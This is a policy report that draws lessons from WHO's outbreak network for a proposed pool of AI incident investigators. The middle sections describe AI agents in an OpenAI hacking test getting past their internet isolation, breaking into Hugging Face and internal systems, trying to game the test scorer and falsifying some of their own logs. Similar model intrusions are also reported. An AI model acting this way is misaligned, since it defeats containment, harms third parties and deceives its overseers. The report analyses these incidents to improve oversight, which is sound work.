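WHO has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1947, and its virologists began analysing samples from a patient in Hanoi before the first alert, according to Heymann and Rodier's *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004). They soon ruled out influenza. WHO was then asking people who already worked together to take on a new problem, which is easier than bringing strangers together during an emergency.

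The remote work also depended on people on site. GOARN, which had about 120 partners at the time, sent teams to China, Hong Kong, Vietnam and Singapore. Their members make up most of the 78 experts in the regional figures. They collected information that blood samples could not provide, such as which patients had shared a ward.

### China's delay

WHO had asked China about a possible outbreak three months before the alert. In late November 2002 a Canadian system that scans the news picked up reports of influenza in mainland China, and WHO requested information on 5 and 11 December. China replied in detail on 12 December, saying that laboratories had analysed 23 influenza samples and that the number of cases was normal for the season.

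Heymann and Rodier, who led WHO's work on communicable diseases, don't suggest that this reply was false. Influenza and SARS seem to have been spreading in Guangdong at the same time, and WHO took good data about one as reassurance about both.

On 10 February 2003 WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease said to have killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. The next day China officially reported 300 cases and five deaths. A day later it added that the outbreak had begun on 16 November and was coming under control. WHO experts were in Beijing by late February, but the government didn't let them travel to Guangdong until early April, about three weeks after the global alert.

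WHO needed China's consent to send the team, but laboratories could look for the virus without that consent, because by March hospitals in several other places had SARS patients from whom they could get samples. An AI developer that refuses access is in a stronger position than China was, because its agent can do harm in ten countries without leaving a copy in any of them for investigators to examine.

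### What stopped SARS

WHO declared the SARS epidemic over on 5 July 2003, less than four months after its first alert. The disease had reached 26 countries and caused at least 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Mackenzie and Merianos put the economic cost at close to $40 billion.

Health authorities contained SARS with old methods. They found patients early, isolated them, traced their contacts and protected hospital staff from infection. Countries were using these methods before laboratories identified the virus, so the identification probably contributed less to stopping SARS than its fame suggests.

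The virus was easier to contain because people with SARS were most infectious when they were most ill, and they rarely passed it on without symptoms. Someone who could infect many others was therefore usually sick enough for a doctor to notice. Learning this may have been the most useful result of the epidemiologists' remote work, because it let authorities concentrate on patients and relax the quarantine of healthy contacts.

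The influenza pandemic of 2009 offers a rough comparison. GOARN had grown by then, and the revised International Health Regulations had been in force for nearly two years, yet the virus killed an estimated 284,400 people in 16 months. Influenza can spread before people feel ill, so isolating patients can't stop it. We can't know how 2003 would have gone without the network, but the comparison suggests that the virus's behaviour determined whether containment was possible, and that the network affected how quickly it happened. Mackenzie and Merianos also attribute containment partly to the virus's behaviour, which is some evidence for this because Mackenzie, as a former chair of GOARN's Steering Committee, had reason to emphasise the network.

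### What WHO may tell GOARN's partners

SARS gave governments a reason to hurry the revision of the Regulations, but the revised Regulations reduced what GOARN's partners could learn from WHO. Until then, WHO had sent a weekly Outbreak Verification List to subscribers including national health authorities, UN agencies, laboratories and charities, many of them GOARN partners. Mackenzie and colleagues explain that WHO discontinued the list because the revised Regulations implied that it would keep states' reports confidential.

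In effect, information now falls into three classes. WHO shares confidential reports with the national offices that states have named under the Regulations. GOARN's partners see alerts, requests for assistance and mission details on a private website, and WHO holds a weekly operational call with them. They have no privileged access to the confidential reports, even when WHO is about to ask them for experts. Everybody else sees what WHO publishes.

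A state may well report an outbreak sooner if it knows that the report won't be shared with several hundred institutions that week. But a laboratory can't offer a useful test for an outbreak it hasn't heard about. It's hard to tell whether WHO has gained more from franker reports than it has lost in offers of help. AI developers would face a similar choice about how much to tell a pool of experts, and the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what they might ask for in return.

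### How two companies found they had the same case

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and the agents supposedly cut off from the internet. The agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face.

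On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials (digital keys to accounts) among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because an intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they linked the cases within a day by comparing what they had, but they did not make that comparison until nine days after the attack began.

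OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to one of its hacking tests and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. As with China's influenza data in December 2002, the responders had an explanation that fitted what they saw, and they didn't find out how much more was going on.

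The responders also cannot take full credit for ending the attack. Hugging Face acted against the intruders, but many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the outside investigators could not find out why.

### Three outsiders in OpenAI's offices

Through its own lawyers, OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. OpenAI and the non-profits published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after the two companies linked their cases.

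Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe an investigation that was unusually open but still had narrow limits. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data, but had no direct access to the company's systems. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing, which a small AI institute couldn't easily afford.

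OpenAI chose the period the outsiders could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The outsiders also agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The outsiders say nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where the report notes it.

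They could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers had no access either. METR had asked for much more in a proposal published that same month. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

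The records were open to doubt. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main channel the agents used to communicate. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some entries. The falsifications the researchers found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out more skilful ones. Virologists may contaminate a sample by accident, but they don't have to worry about deliberate falsification by the virus they are studying.

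The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls this analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators checked what they could but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. An AI institute with its own computers could have a second, unrelated model read the same transcripts. Hugging Face used openly available models for its own forensic work, which shows this is feasible.

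More time improved the investigation. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, but on their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. Cotra said they didn't understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had held them to the two days it originally offered, they would have published a poorer account and might not have known it.

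### What the outsiders added

In its first public statement on the incident (2026), OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. The invited investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded instead that most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still treated the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

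What a developer should do next depends on which explanation is right. If agents are trying to get the solutions, the developer can lock the solutions away. If they are trying to learn how the scorer works, they could target any system that might contain a clue about scoring. The outsiders haven't proved their explanation, but their work has let other people know that OpenAI's is disputed.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, criticised the scope of the investigation even though his own chief scientist took part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal systems, which went on until 19 July, probably mattered more than the attack on Hugging Face. The outside investigators could not examine the takeover. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the fuller account, covering events before and after the attack,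 came from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues could not check that account because they did not see it before publication.

METR and Redwood also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators next time. They say this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. WHO accepted a similar trade-off when it ended the Outbreak Verification List. But WHO was protecting reports made by states that had suffered an outbreak, while METR and Redwood were dealing with the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

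Governments can demand evidence without waiting for an invitation. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can reach documents that a company would not show invited investigators, but it is of little use to an AI institute abroad.

Access has improved since August, at least formally. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months.

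Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

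These evaluators are all private organisations. Having them inside a developer would help a foreign government only if their agreements let them share evidence with that government's investigators, so AI institutes still need to sign their own access agreements in advance.

### What could replace a virus sample

A laboratory that receives a virus sample can grow more of it, run its own tests and send some to another laboratory. If their results agree, neither has to take the other's word for them. No single kind of AI evidence allows all of this.

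| AI evidence | Nearest equivalent for a virus | What investigators can do with it | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | a live culture | run any test and study how the model works inside | OpenAI locked away the main model |
| Supervised use of the exact model on the developer's computers | asking the laboratory that holds the culture to run a test | run new experiments, which the developer can watch | not possible with the main model |
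| Transcripts and logs | patients' records | reconstruct this incident | about 1,300 transcripts, read on site |
| A test that provokes the same behaviour | a diagnostic test | check other models | OpenAI built one for its own use |

A model's weights are the closest equivalent to a virus sample, but the institutes shouldn't share them, especially if the model has just attacked another company. Each institute that held a copy would be another place the weights could leak from. Laboratory accidents in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caused new SARS infections after WHO had declared the epidemic over.

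OpenAI therefore had a good reason to lock the model away, but this kept investigators from experimenting on it. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete. An obvious experiment would be to give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still looked for a way out. Without that experiment, investigators of the attack are where the SARS virologists were in late March, when they had a likely cause but had not yet tested it in monkeys. A developer could instead keep one sealed copy of the model on isolated computers and let approved investigators run experiments there.

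A test that provokes the behaviour is the easiest evidence to share. After the attack, OpenAI built one to measure how often a model tries to break into the systems around it during a hacking test. It found that the behaviour could become more than 100 times rarer when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. Because OpenAI was reporting on its own models, others should check the result. An AI institute could do so with a model it already has access to, and could run the same test on other developers' models without access to the one that attacked Hugging Face.

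There is reason to think such checks would find problems. A METR report from May 2026, drawing on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. But a developer who has the test can train a model to pass it without removing the underlying tendency, so the institutes should keep some versions of each test private.

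### Which findings the institutes could exchange

The AI institutes could adapt WHO's three classes of information. Only the investigators and the affected country would see the most restricted class, which would hold raw transcripts, personal data and working attack methods. The second class would go to all ten institutes and cover which model was involved, what it had been asked to do, which safeguards were off, what traces it left and how other models did on the test. It should also include tests that found nothing, so that other institutes don't repeat them. The third class would be public and cover what happened, who was affected, how sure the investigators are and what the developer wouldn't show them.

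Investigators need to share traces such as server names, account names and stolen credentials fastest. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. If they had it by 16 July and had been able to send it to the main developers' security teams, OpenAI might have recognised it up to four days earlier. The institutes could pass on lists of such traces without publishing them. They could also exchange credentials in a scrambled form that reveals a match without revealing the credential.

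A flaw in widely used software should be reported first to the company that can repair it, as OpenAI did with the flaws its agents had exploited. The affected country should decide what information leaves its systems, except for warnings to other victims.

Explanations need more care than traces. OpenAI's July account of the motive was reasonable for the day after the discovery, but people go on repeating such early accounts. The institutes could label each explanation as suspected or confirmed, with confirmation requiring a second team to reproduce the behaviour. During SARS, several laboratories working separately on the same question stopped an early mistake from becoming the official answer.

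In a large incident, one institute could read transcripts, another could experiment on the model, and a third could examine the victim's logs, and they could compare results on a short daily call. At least two teams should read some of the same transcripts before seeing each other's conclusions. That takes extra hours, but a second team might have noticed in the first week that a supposed project phase was an agent's name. All this requires developers to give investigators secure remote access to the evidence, so that they can work from their own institutes instead of having to travel to San Francisco.

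## When every member needs its own experts: COVID-19

Lending experts works best when an emergency stays in one place, because institutions elsewhere have people to spare. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and GOARN's partners had outbreaks of their own. The network kept sending experts, but only about 250 in more than three years. AI institutes could face the same problem if a fault appeared in a model used in all ten of their countries.

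### Separate emergencies and simultaneous ones

Suppose each of ten AI institutes has a one-in-ten chance, in any month, of an incident that would occupy six investigators for that month. If each institute employed its own investigators, the ten would need 60 in total. A shared pool of 18 could handle three incidents at once. If the incidents are unrelated, four or more institutes would have one in only 1.3 per cent of months, so the pool would run short about once in six and a half years.

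Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance each month of a single fault that affects all ten countries. Average demand is still six people a month, but the countries need 60 people in one month out of ten and none in the rest. A pool of 18 would be far too small, and it would probably have nobody to lend, because those 18 people work for institutes that would each need six people themselves.

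Unrelated incidents can overwhelm a pool too, if they become common enough. If they were three times as frequent, four or more countries would have an incident in about a third of months. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to become far more widespread within months.

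An emergency can also reach everyone at different times. In 2020, COVID-19 cases peaked in New York in April and in Florida and California around July and August. *Pandemic risk management* (2020) uses these dates to describe a hypothetical alliance in which the three states would have lent one another medical equipment. *From predictions to prescriptions* (2020) models ventilator lending among US states and finds that they could have eliminated shortages by sharing no more than 10 per cent of their supply at any time.

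The result depends on how much each lender has to keep. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020) found that the US national stockpile would be enough if more than 40 per cent of existing ventilators were free for COVID-19 patients. If less than 25 per cent were free, it might not be enough in the worst scenarios, even with the extra machines expected from manufacturers. For an AI institute, the corresponding figure is the share of staff it could spare from ordinary testing.

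These results come from models, and in practice a governor who expects a peak in July may refuse to lend in April. But they suggest that a pool can keep working through a widespread emergency if the peaks are far enough apart.

### GOARN's COVID-19 deployments

GOARN had completed 124 deployments for COVID-19 by 20 November 2020 and 192 by 12 October 2021, according to two issues of WHO's *Weekly Operational Update on COVID-19* (2020, 2021). By December 2021, according to a CDC account of its work with the network, 210 experts from about 40 partner institutions had supported 41 countries and territories, in person or remotely. GOARN had more than 270 partners by then, so roughly six out of seven had provided no experts.

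Salmon and colleagues put the total at 249 experts in 46 countries and areas by 5 May 2023. They also give 249 as the number of deployments, so the number of different people may be lower. Either way, the total is far below the 900 or more experts GOARN deployed to West Africa for Ebola. The two counts may use different definitions, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

In the Western Pacific, 72 experts went on 89 missions to 12 countries and areas between 1 January 2020 and 5 May 2023. They spent 4,558 days in the field, or about 51 days a mission. The period lasted 1,221 days, so GOARN had an average of fewer than four people in the field each day, in a region of 1.9 billion. If missions elsewhere lasted as long, the worldwide average was about ten.

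The median mission lasted 36 days, less than the average, because a few very long missions raised the average. The longest, in Papua New Guinea, lasted 139 days according to Salmon and colleagues and 191 according to Salmon and Effler. Papua New Guinea, the Philippines and China together received 70 of the 89 missions.

The region's own institutions also lent few people to others during COVID-19, according to Salmon and Effler's records. They had sent 54 people to West Africa for Ebola, but for COVID-19 they sent two outside the region, plus one to help with vaccination in Africa. Travel rules must account for part of the drop, but it is also what we would expect if institutions kept their staff for the outbreak at home.

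### What kept experts at home

Twenty-four of the 89 missions took place in the first quarter of 2020. One was a joint mission in China by WHO and Chinese experts in February, when most other countries still had few cases. Only two missions took place in the second quarter. Salmon and colleagues link the fall to closed borders, travel restrictions and quarantine. Airlines cancelled flights, governments kept changing their testing rules, and some experts fell ill or tested positive after WHO had selected them. WHO also had to explain to some focal points that GOARN was still sending people.

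Remote work would spare an AI evaluator most of these obstacles, but perhaps not the shortage of senior experts. Salmon and colleagues describe how senior experts who would normally have gone abroad had to stay for the response in their own countries, so GOARN sent some people with very little international field experience. Many of the candidates partners proposed didn't meet the minimum requirements, perhaps because junior staff saw a chance to gain experience. A coordinator in a shared emergency could therefore receive plenty of offers and still find few suitable people among them.

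We don't know how many requests went unfilled. Salmon and colleagues say that requests increased and revealed a shortage of trained staff in the countries that made them, but they count only the missions that happened. We can't judge whether 89 missions is a good record without knowing how many requests there were.

Experts also gave feedback after their missions. They reported that longer stays helped them understand local conditions, adapt their advice and win the trust of national officials who were under great strain. All this feedback came from people who managed to go. Experts whose employers did not release them could have explained what would have persuaded those employers, so a future AI pool should also collect feedback from experts who could not go.

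### How small GOARN is

GOARN has had an average of about 13 people in the field since 2000, which would have been too few for a pandemic even if every border had stayed open. CDC reports only "over 10,000 person-days" for 3,500 deployments, or less than three days each. That looks like a slip, so this report uses Salmon and Effler's figure of 121,000 person-days.

By July 2015, the CDC had sent more than 1,200 employees to West Africa for Ebola, for over 50,000 person-workdays, according to Frieden and Damon. In about 16 months, one agency had supplied more than 40 per cent of what GOARN supplied worldwide in over 24 years. Frieden and Damon concluded that GOARN needed more staff, with a wider range of skills, who could deploy quickly and stay longer.

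Even during that effort, the CDC had work to do at home, although very few people caught Ebola in the United States. Its staff visited 81 hospitals and other facilities to help them prepare, and health departments monitored more than 20,000 travellers from the affected countries. By mid-May 2015 the CDC had given more than 1,200 travellers additional screening, and none of them had Ebola. An AI attack on one country could create similar work elsewhere, as institutes in other countries checked whether they were being attacked too.

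Thirteen people can't replace national health services everywhere at once. If an emergency hit all ten members of an AI pool together, five people on call would amount to one person for every two members, so every institute still needs enough staff of its own to begin an investigation.

### Which AI incidents would affect everyone

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that AI safety incidents now affect millions of users worldwide. A break-in to one country's hospital computers would normally leave the other nine institutes free to help, but if a popular model began to reveal its users' private data, all ten might need evaluators at the same time.

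To sort incidents, a coordinator can ask whether the cause also threatens other members at the same time. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Incident | Local or shared | Why | What other institutes could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into one country's hospital computers | local | the damage and most of the traces are in one place | forensic specialists and evaluators |
| Criminals use AI to attack one country's power grid | local, unless they repeat it elsewhere | one set of victims at first | forensic specialists, an adviser on incident command |
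| Faked videos of candidates spread before a national election | local | most countries vote at other times | people who can trace how the videos were made |
| A widely used model reveals users' private data | shared | the same model serves every country | test results, few people |
| Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards spread online | shared | anyone can use them anywhere | tests of the safeguards and of any repair |
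| Somebody steals an advanced model and publishes it | shared | nobody can recall the copies | findings about what the model can do |

Some real incidents don't fit neatly into either group. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Each organisation had its own servers to examine, but all three needed to know why the models did it. The intrusion into Hugging Face damaged one company's systems, but customers in many countries had reason to worry about their data. In such cases the work on the victims' computers is local and the work on the model is shared, so the coordinator should classify tasks rather than whole incidents.

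No one will know at the start how far an incident reaches. A director who has just heard about an attack on a neighbouring country's power grid will probably keep her forensic specialists until she is sure her own country's grid is safe. This is another reason to share traces of an attack quickly, since an institute that searches for them and finds nothing can release people sooner.

COVID-19 peaked in different places over a period of months, but a faulty update to an AI model can reach users in every country within a day. That leaves little room for the staggered lending that worked in the ventilator models. A developer that runs the AI model on its own computers can repair or withdraw it everywhere at once, but it can't do this for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

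An AI crisis may not affect every member, because AI use varies widely between countries. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while estimated rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America are below 10 per cent. A country with few users might have little to do at home, but its institute is unlikely to have many experts to lend.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, governments wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. They pointed out that the most advanced models cross borders in their development, use and effects. That is a good reason to cooperate, but it also makes countries more likely to face emergencies at the same time, when they will have few experts to lend one another.

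### What members could still share

One advantage of a shared fault is that a single team can study it for every country. Suppose that in each country four of the six investigators would study the model and two would examine local damage. If one team of four studied the model for all ten countries, total demand would fall from 60 people to 24. A second team to check the first would raise it to 28. A pool of 18 would still be ten people short, instead of 42. The saving depends heavily on the split, though. If only one investigator in six were studying the model, a single shared analysis would reduce the total only to 51.

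During the pandemic, WHO could share knowledge far more widely than it could send experts. By November 2020, GOARN had completed 124 deployments, and more than 4.6 million people had registered on WHO's platform for free online courses. Registering for a course doesn't mean finishing it or using it, so the two numbers don't measure the same kind of help. But WHO could offer a course to another thousand nurses at almost no cost, and it had no similar way to increase the number of epidemiologists.

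Training can help a network's members even when they lend each other no experts. *Opportunities and aspirations* (Kim and Tak, 2025) reports that South Korea's three GOARN partners had made no deployments through the network in 15 years. But an officer from the country's disease control agency, where both authors work, had taken a five-day GOARN course in 2018. The officer used its methods at home during COVID-19 and taught them to newly hired investigators. AI institutes that train together could benefit in the same way during a crisis when none of them can spare experts.

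A shared analysis should transfer well in AI, because copies of the same model version are identical, whereas patients differ and viruses mutate. Institutes would still have to trust a result they hadn't produced, though the work on common evaluation practice that the AI Security Institute described in July 2026 should make that easier. Any mistake in the analysis would transfer too, so the second team is worth paying for.

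Remote work lets one expert help several countries. During the pandemic, a team of two went to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands while a senior colleague advised them remotely. According to WHO, GOARN's support for a measles response in Mongolia in 2025 began with a remote deployment, followed by help on site. Two-thirds of the partners that Parry and colleagues surveyed in 2022 were interested in working remotely.

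But GOARN has used remote support too little to show how far it can go. CDC's figure of 210 experts already includes remote support, and Salmon and Effler mention only one expert in the Western Pacific who gave it during the pandemic. Working remotely also gives an investigator no more hours beyond the travel time it saves, so if she advises four institutes, each gets about a quarter of her week.

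Members could also divide the tasks. One institute could check, for example, whether the developer's fix works in other languages. The British and Canadian governments took a small step towards this in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Under such a plan, an institute may drop its task when its own government wants something else. Senior epidemiologists stayed in their own countries during COVID-19 for much the same reason. The coordinator should therefore give each task to an institute whose own government urgently needs the answer, and have a second institute ready to take over.

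The scarcest experts may be the developer's engineers. If ten institutes contacted them separately, the engineers would spend hours answering the same questions, and a small country might wait longest. In April 2020, six north-eastern US states agreed to buy critical medical equipment together to avoid bidding against one another. AI institutes could likewise send the developer one list of questions and share the answers.

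The European Union added a reserve to its civil protection system, which had relied on countries to offer whatever they could spare after a disaster. The European Commission's *rescEU* explains that this became harder when several countries faced the same kind of disaster at once. In a 2020 factsheet, also called *rescEU*, the Commission described the need to respond to such emergencies as a clear lesson of the pandemic and planned for the EU to acquire equipment directly.

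An AI pool could employ a few investigators itself, so that no national institute could call them home. Five investigators would be far too few to meet a need for 60, but in a shared emergency they could run the common analysis and help the smallest institutes examine local damage, since those institutes would be least able to do both at once.

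## Who runs the pool, who pays and what happens when a large member leaves

If a pool employs investigators, somebody has to sign their contracts, pay them and take responsibility for their mistakes. GOARN leaves this to WHO, which houses its secretariat and provides much of its money. This arrangement gave the network offices, lawyers and insurance from the start, but it also made GOARN dependent on WHO's budget and vulnerable to disputes among WHO's member states. In January 2025 the United States, WHO's largest contributor, announced that it was leaving. Six days later the US CDC, which had sent more people through GOARN than any other organization outside WHO, told its staff to stop working with WHO.

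### What the Steering Committee controls

WHO has a permanent seat on the Steering Committee, according to WHO's *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) strategy 2022-2026* (2023). Representatives of partner institutions fill the other 20. Between 2018 and 2022, these institutions included the Chinese disease control agency, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Institut Pasteur in Dakar and an Argentine institute for viral diseases. The three American institutions were the CDC, Tulane University and the University of Nebraska.

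WHO has far more influence than its one seat in 21 on the committee suggests. It employs the support team, signs the experts' contracts and works out with the affected state what help to request. The committee's published list of functions doesn't let it start a mission that WHO opposes or prolong one that WHO wants to end. When the Ebola response wound down in May 2014, a partner that disagreed could protest or send its own people, but it couldn't use GOARN to overrule WHO.

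GOARN's committee reserves no seats for countries as recipients of its experts. Its 2022 strategy drew on a survey of focal points, 28 interviews and workshops, but WHO acknowledges that nobody specifically sought the views of countries. That is a strange omission for a service that exists to help them. Institutes that lend evaluators could easily make the same mistake, since they would be designing the pool among themselves. Reserving two seats for governments that have recently asked for help, or might have to, would be a simple precaution.

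### Admitting partners without knowing what they can do

The committee also approves new partners. The network has grown from 67 institutions at the founding meeting to more than 320 partners, by Salmon's count in *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (2024). Mackenzie and colleagues explain that GOARN looked for institutions in more countries because it needed particular skills and languages, and because experts from nearby can arrive sooner.

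GOARN had existed for 22 years by 2022, yet that year's strategy still listed mapping the partners' capacities as a task for the next four years. An incomplete map is tolerable when a request goes to every partner, because one of them will probably answer. But the people running an AI pool of ten institutes and perhaps twenty universities and non-profits would need to know beforehand whether it had any interpretability specialists.

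An AI pool could therefore ask each applicant to name the people it would lend, their skills and the months they could be on call. An institution with nobody to offer could join the training as an observer. It would become a full member once it added someone to the roster, and lose that status if it then had nobody on the roster for, say, two years. These rules would make the membership list shorter and more useful.

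All ten institutes could sit on the committee at first, with a few seats for other members. A two-thirds vote would be enough to admit an applicant. No single government should have a veto, because the home government of a large developer might use it to keep out the evaluators that the developer likes least. Like GOARN's committee, this one should not choose experts for particular missions, since ten governments arguing over a name would waste the first day of a mission.

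### The growing part of the regional offices

At first, WHO's headquarters in Geneva did most of the coordination. Outbreaks such as leptospirosis in the Philippines, cholera in Papua New Guinea and H1N1 influenza in Mexico gave the regional offices a larger role, according to Mackenzie and colleagues. GOARN's website says that some of its support team now work in those offices too. The 2022 strategy credits 12 people in the support team and eight regional focal points, so a small staff serves several hundred institutions.

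Staff in a regional office know the ministry asking for help and the nearby laboratories, and they work similar hours. The disadvantage is an extra layer of approval, which already irritated some of the people WHO borrowed for Cox's Bazar.

The AI institutes could share duty across time zones without setting up regional bureaucracies. Desks in London, Singapore and Ottawa could each answer calls for eight hours a day, so nobody would have to be on duty all night. Each desk would hold the same roster, contracts and contact numbers and could send an alert without asking the other two, so the pool would keep working if one of the three governments withdrew.

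### A partner of WHO or a part of it?

GOARN's founders wanted a partnership of technical institutions with WHO. Mackenzie and colleagues acknowledge that WHO's central role raises the question of whether WHO is one partner among many or GOARN is really a WHO programme. Ansell, Sondorp and Stevens examined the question in *The promise and challenge of global network governance* (2012).

The case for keeping GOARN close to WHO is mostly practical. WHO can legally sign contracts and bring an expert under the UN's security system. It has offices in the countries where outbreaks happen, and ministries already deal with it. An independent GOARN would have to build or buy all this, and a health minister would have to find out who its experts were before letting them in. WHO's member states have also supported the network more readily as part of WHO's work. In 2003, after SARS, they called the network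 the "operational arm of the global response" and asked the director-general to strengthen it.

But a network that depends on WHO takes on WHO's weaknesses. GOARN's experts have to wait if WHO is reluctant to offend a government, and the support team runs short of money when WHO does. A partner may also give more to a network it helps to run than to one that only sends it requests, though this is hard to measure.

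Ansell, Sondorp and Stevens had already written an external review of GOARN with a fourth author. The review, published in 2011, covered the network's first nine years and concluded that GOARN was capable and effective. Most of the partners approached for the review thought the balance between integration into WHO and independence was "about right", and most regarded WHO as the dominant partner.

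Relying on that answer today would be a mistake. The network's Steering Committee commissioned the review, so the network chose its own reviewer, even if that reviewer was independent. More importantly, the arrangement had mostly worked when the partners gave their answer. That was before the 2014 Ebola epidemic showed how much harm a misjudgement by WHO could do, and long before WHO's largest contributor left.

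### Who pays for a mission

The expert's employer and WHO share the cost of a GOARN mission. An emergency fund may cover WHO's part in the first days, before donors respond to an appeal.

A rough calculation shows how employers and WHO share the cost. If an expert costs her employer $500 a day, and WHO spends $200 a day on her hotel and meals and $2,000 per deployment on her flights, the 3,635 deployments and 121,000 person-days up to the end of 2024 would have cost employers about $60 million and WHO about $31 million. Twelve support staff at $200,000 each would add $2.4 million a year, bringing the network's total to around $6 million a year, with employers paying roughly 40 per cent. All the prices are guesses, and some of the experts were WHO's own staff, but the total is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

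Free lending makes GOARN cheap for WHO, but it favours institutions that can afford to lend experts without charge. The 2022 strategy lists reimbursement for experts' time as one of the barriers to taking part. It also says that the partners will need financial investment to deliver the strategy, and mentions a new World Bank fund for pandemic preparedness as a possible source. That money had not been found when the committee agreed the goals. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the UK foreign ministry paid for a team from Oxford's business school to support the drafting.

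In the network's early years, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gave WHO about $500,000 for a revolving emergency fund. WHO could draw on it immediately to send a team into the field, then refill it when donors paid for the response. The sum is small for an epidemic, but travel is only a small part of the cost, and delays in authorising it can be expensive.

In 2015, WHO's member states created a much larger fund, the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, with a target of $100 million. WHO released $1 million from it on the day the Congolese government declared the 2018 outbreak in Équateur, so the response had money before GOARN had asked for names of experts. Donors may be slowest to refill the fund after a year with many emergencies, as with any fund that relies on them.

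### What an AI pool would cost

The roster proposed earlier, of 30 people with five on call, would be cheap by the standards of AI spending. Suppose an evaluator or coordinator costs $200,000 a year, or about $4,000 a week.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | three people | $600,000 |
| Training | one week for each of 30 people | $120,000 |
| Experts' time on missions | ten missions, each with three people for two weeks | $240,000 |
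| Travel | 30 trips at $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | | $1.11 million |

That is about a tenth of the research funding that governments and foundations pledged at the San Francisco meeting in 2024. A standing group of five investigators would nearly double it.

Computing could cost more than all of this. OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack computing worth about $400,000. Three such cases a year would come to $1.2 million, and a pool that couldn't pay would have to accept the developer's offer of computing. An AI emergency fund should therefore buy computing before tickets. It needs standing contracts with at least two suppliers, because many companies that rent out computing also build AI models or invest in companies that do.

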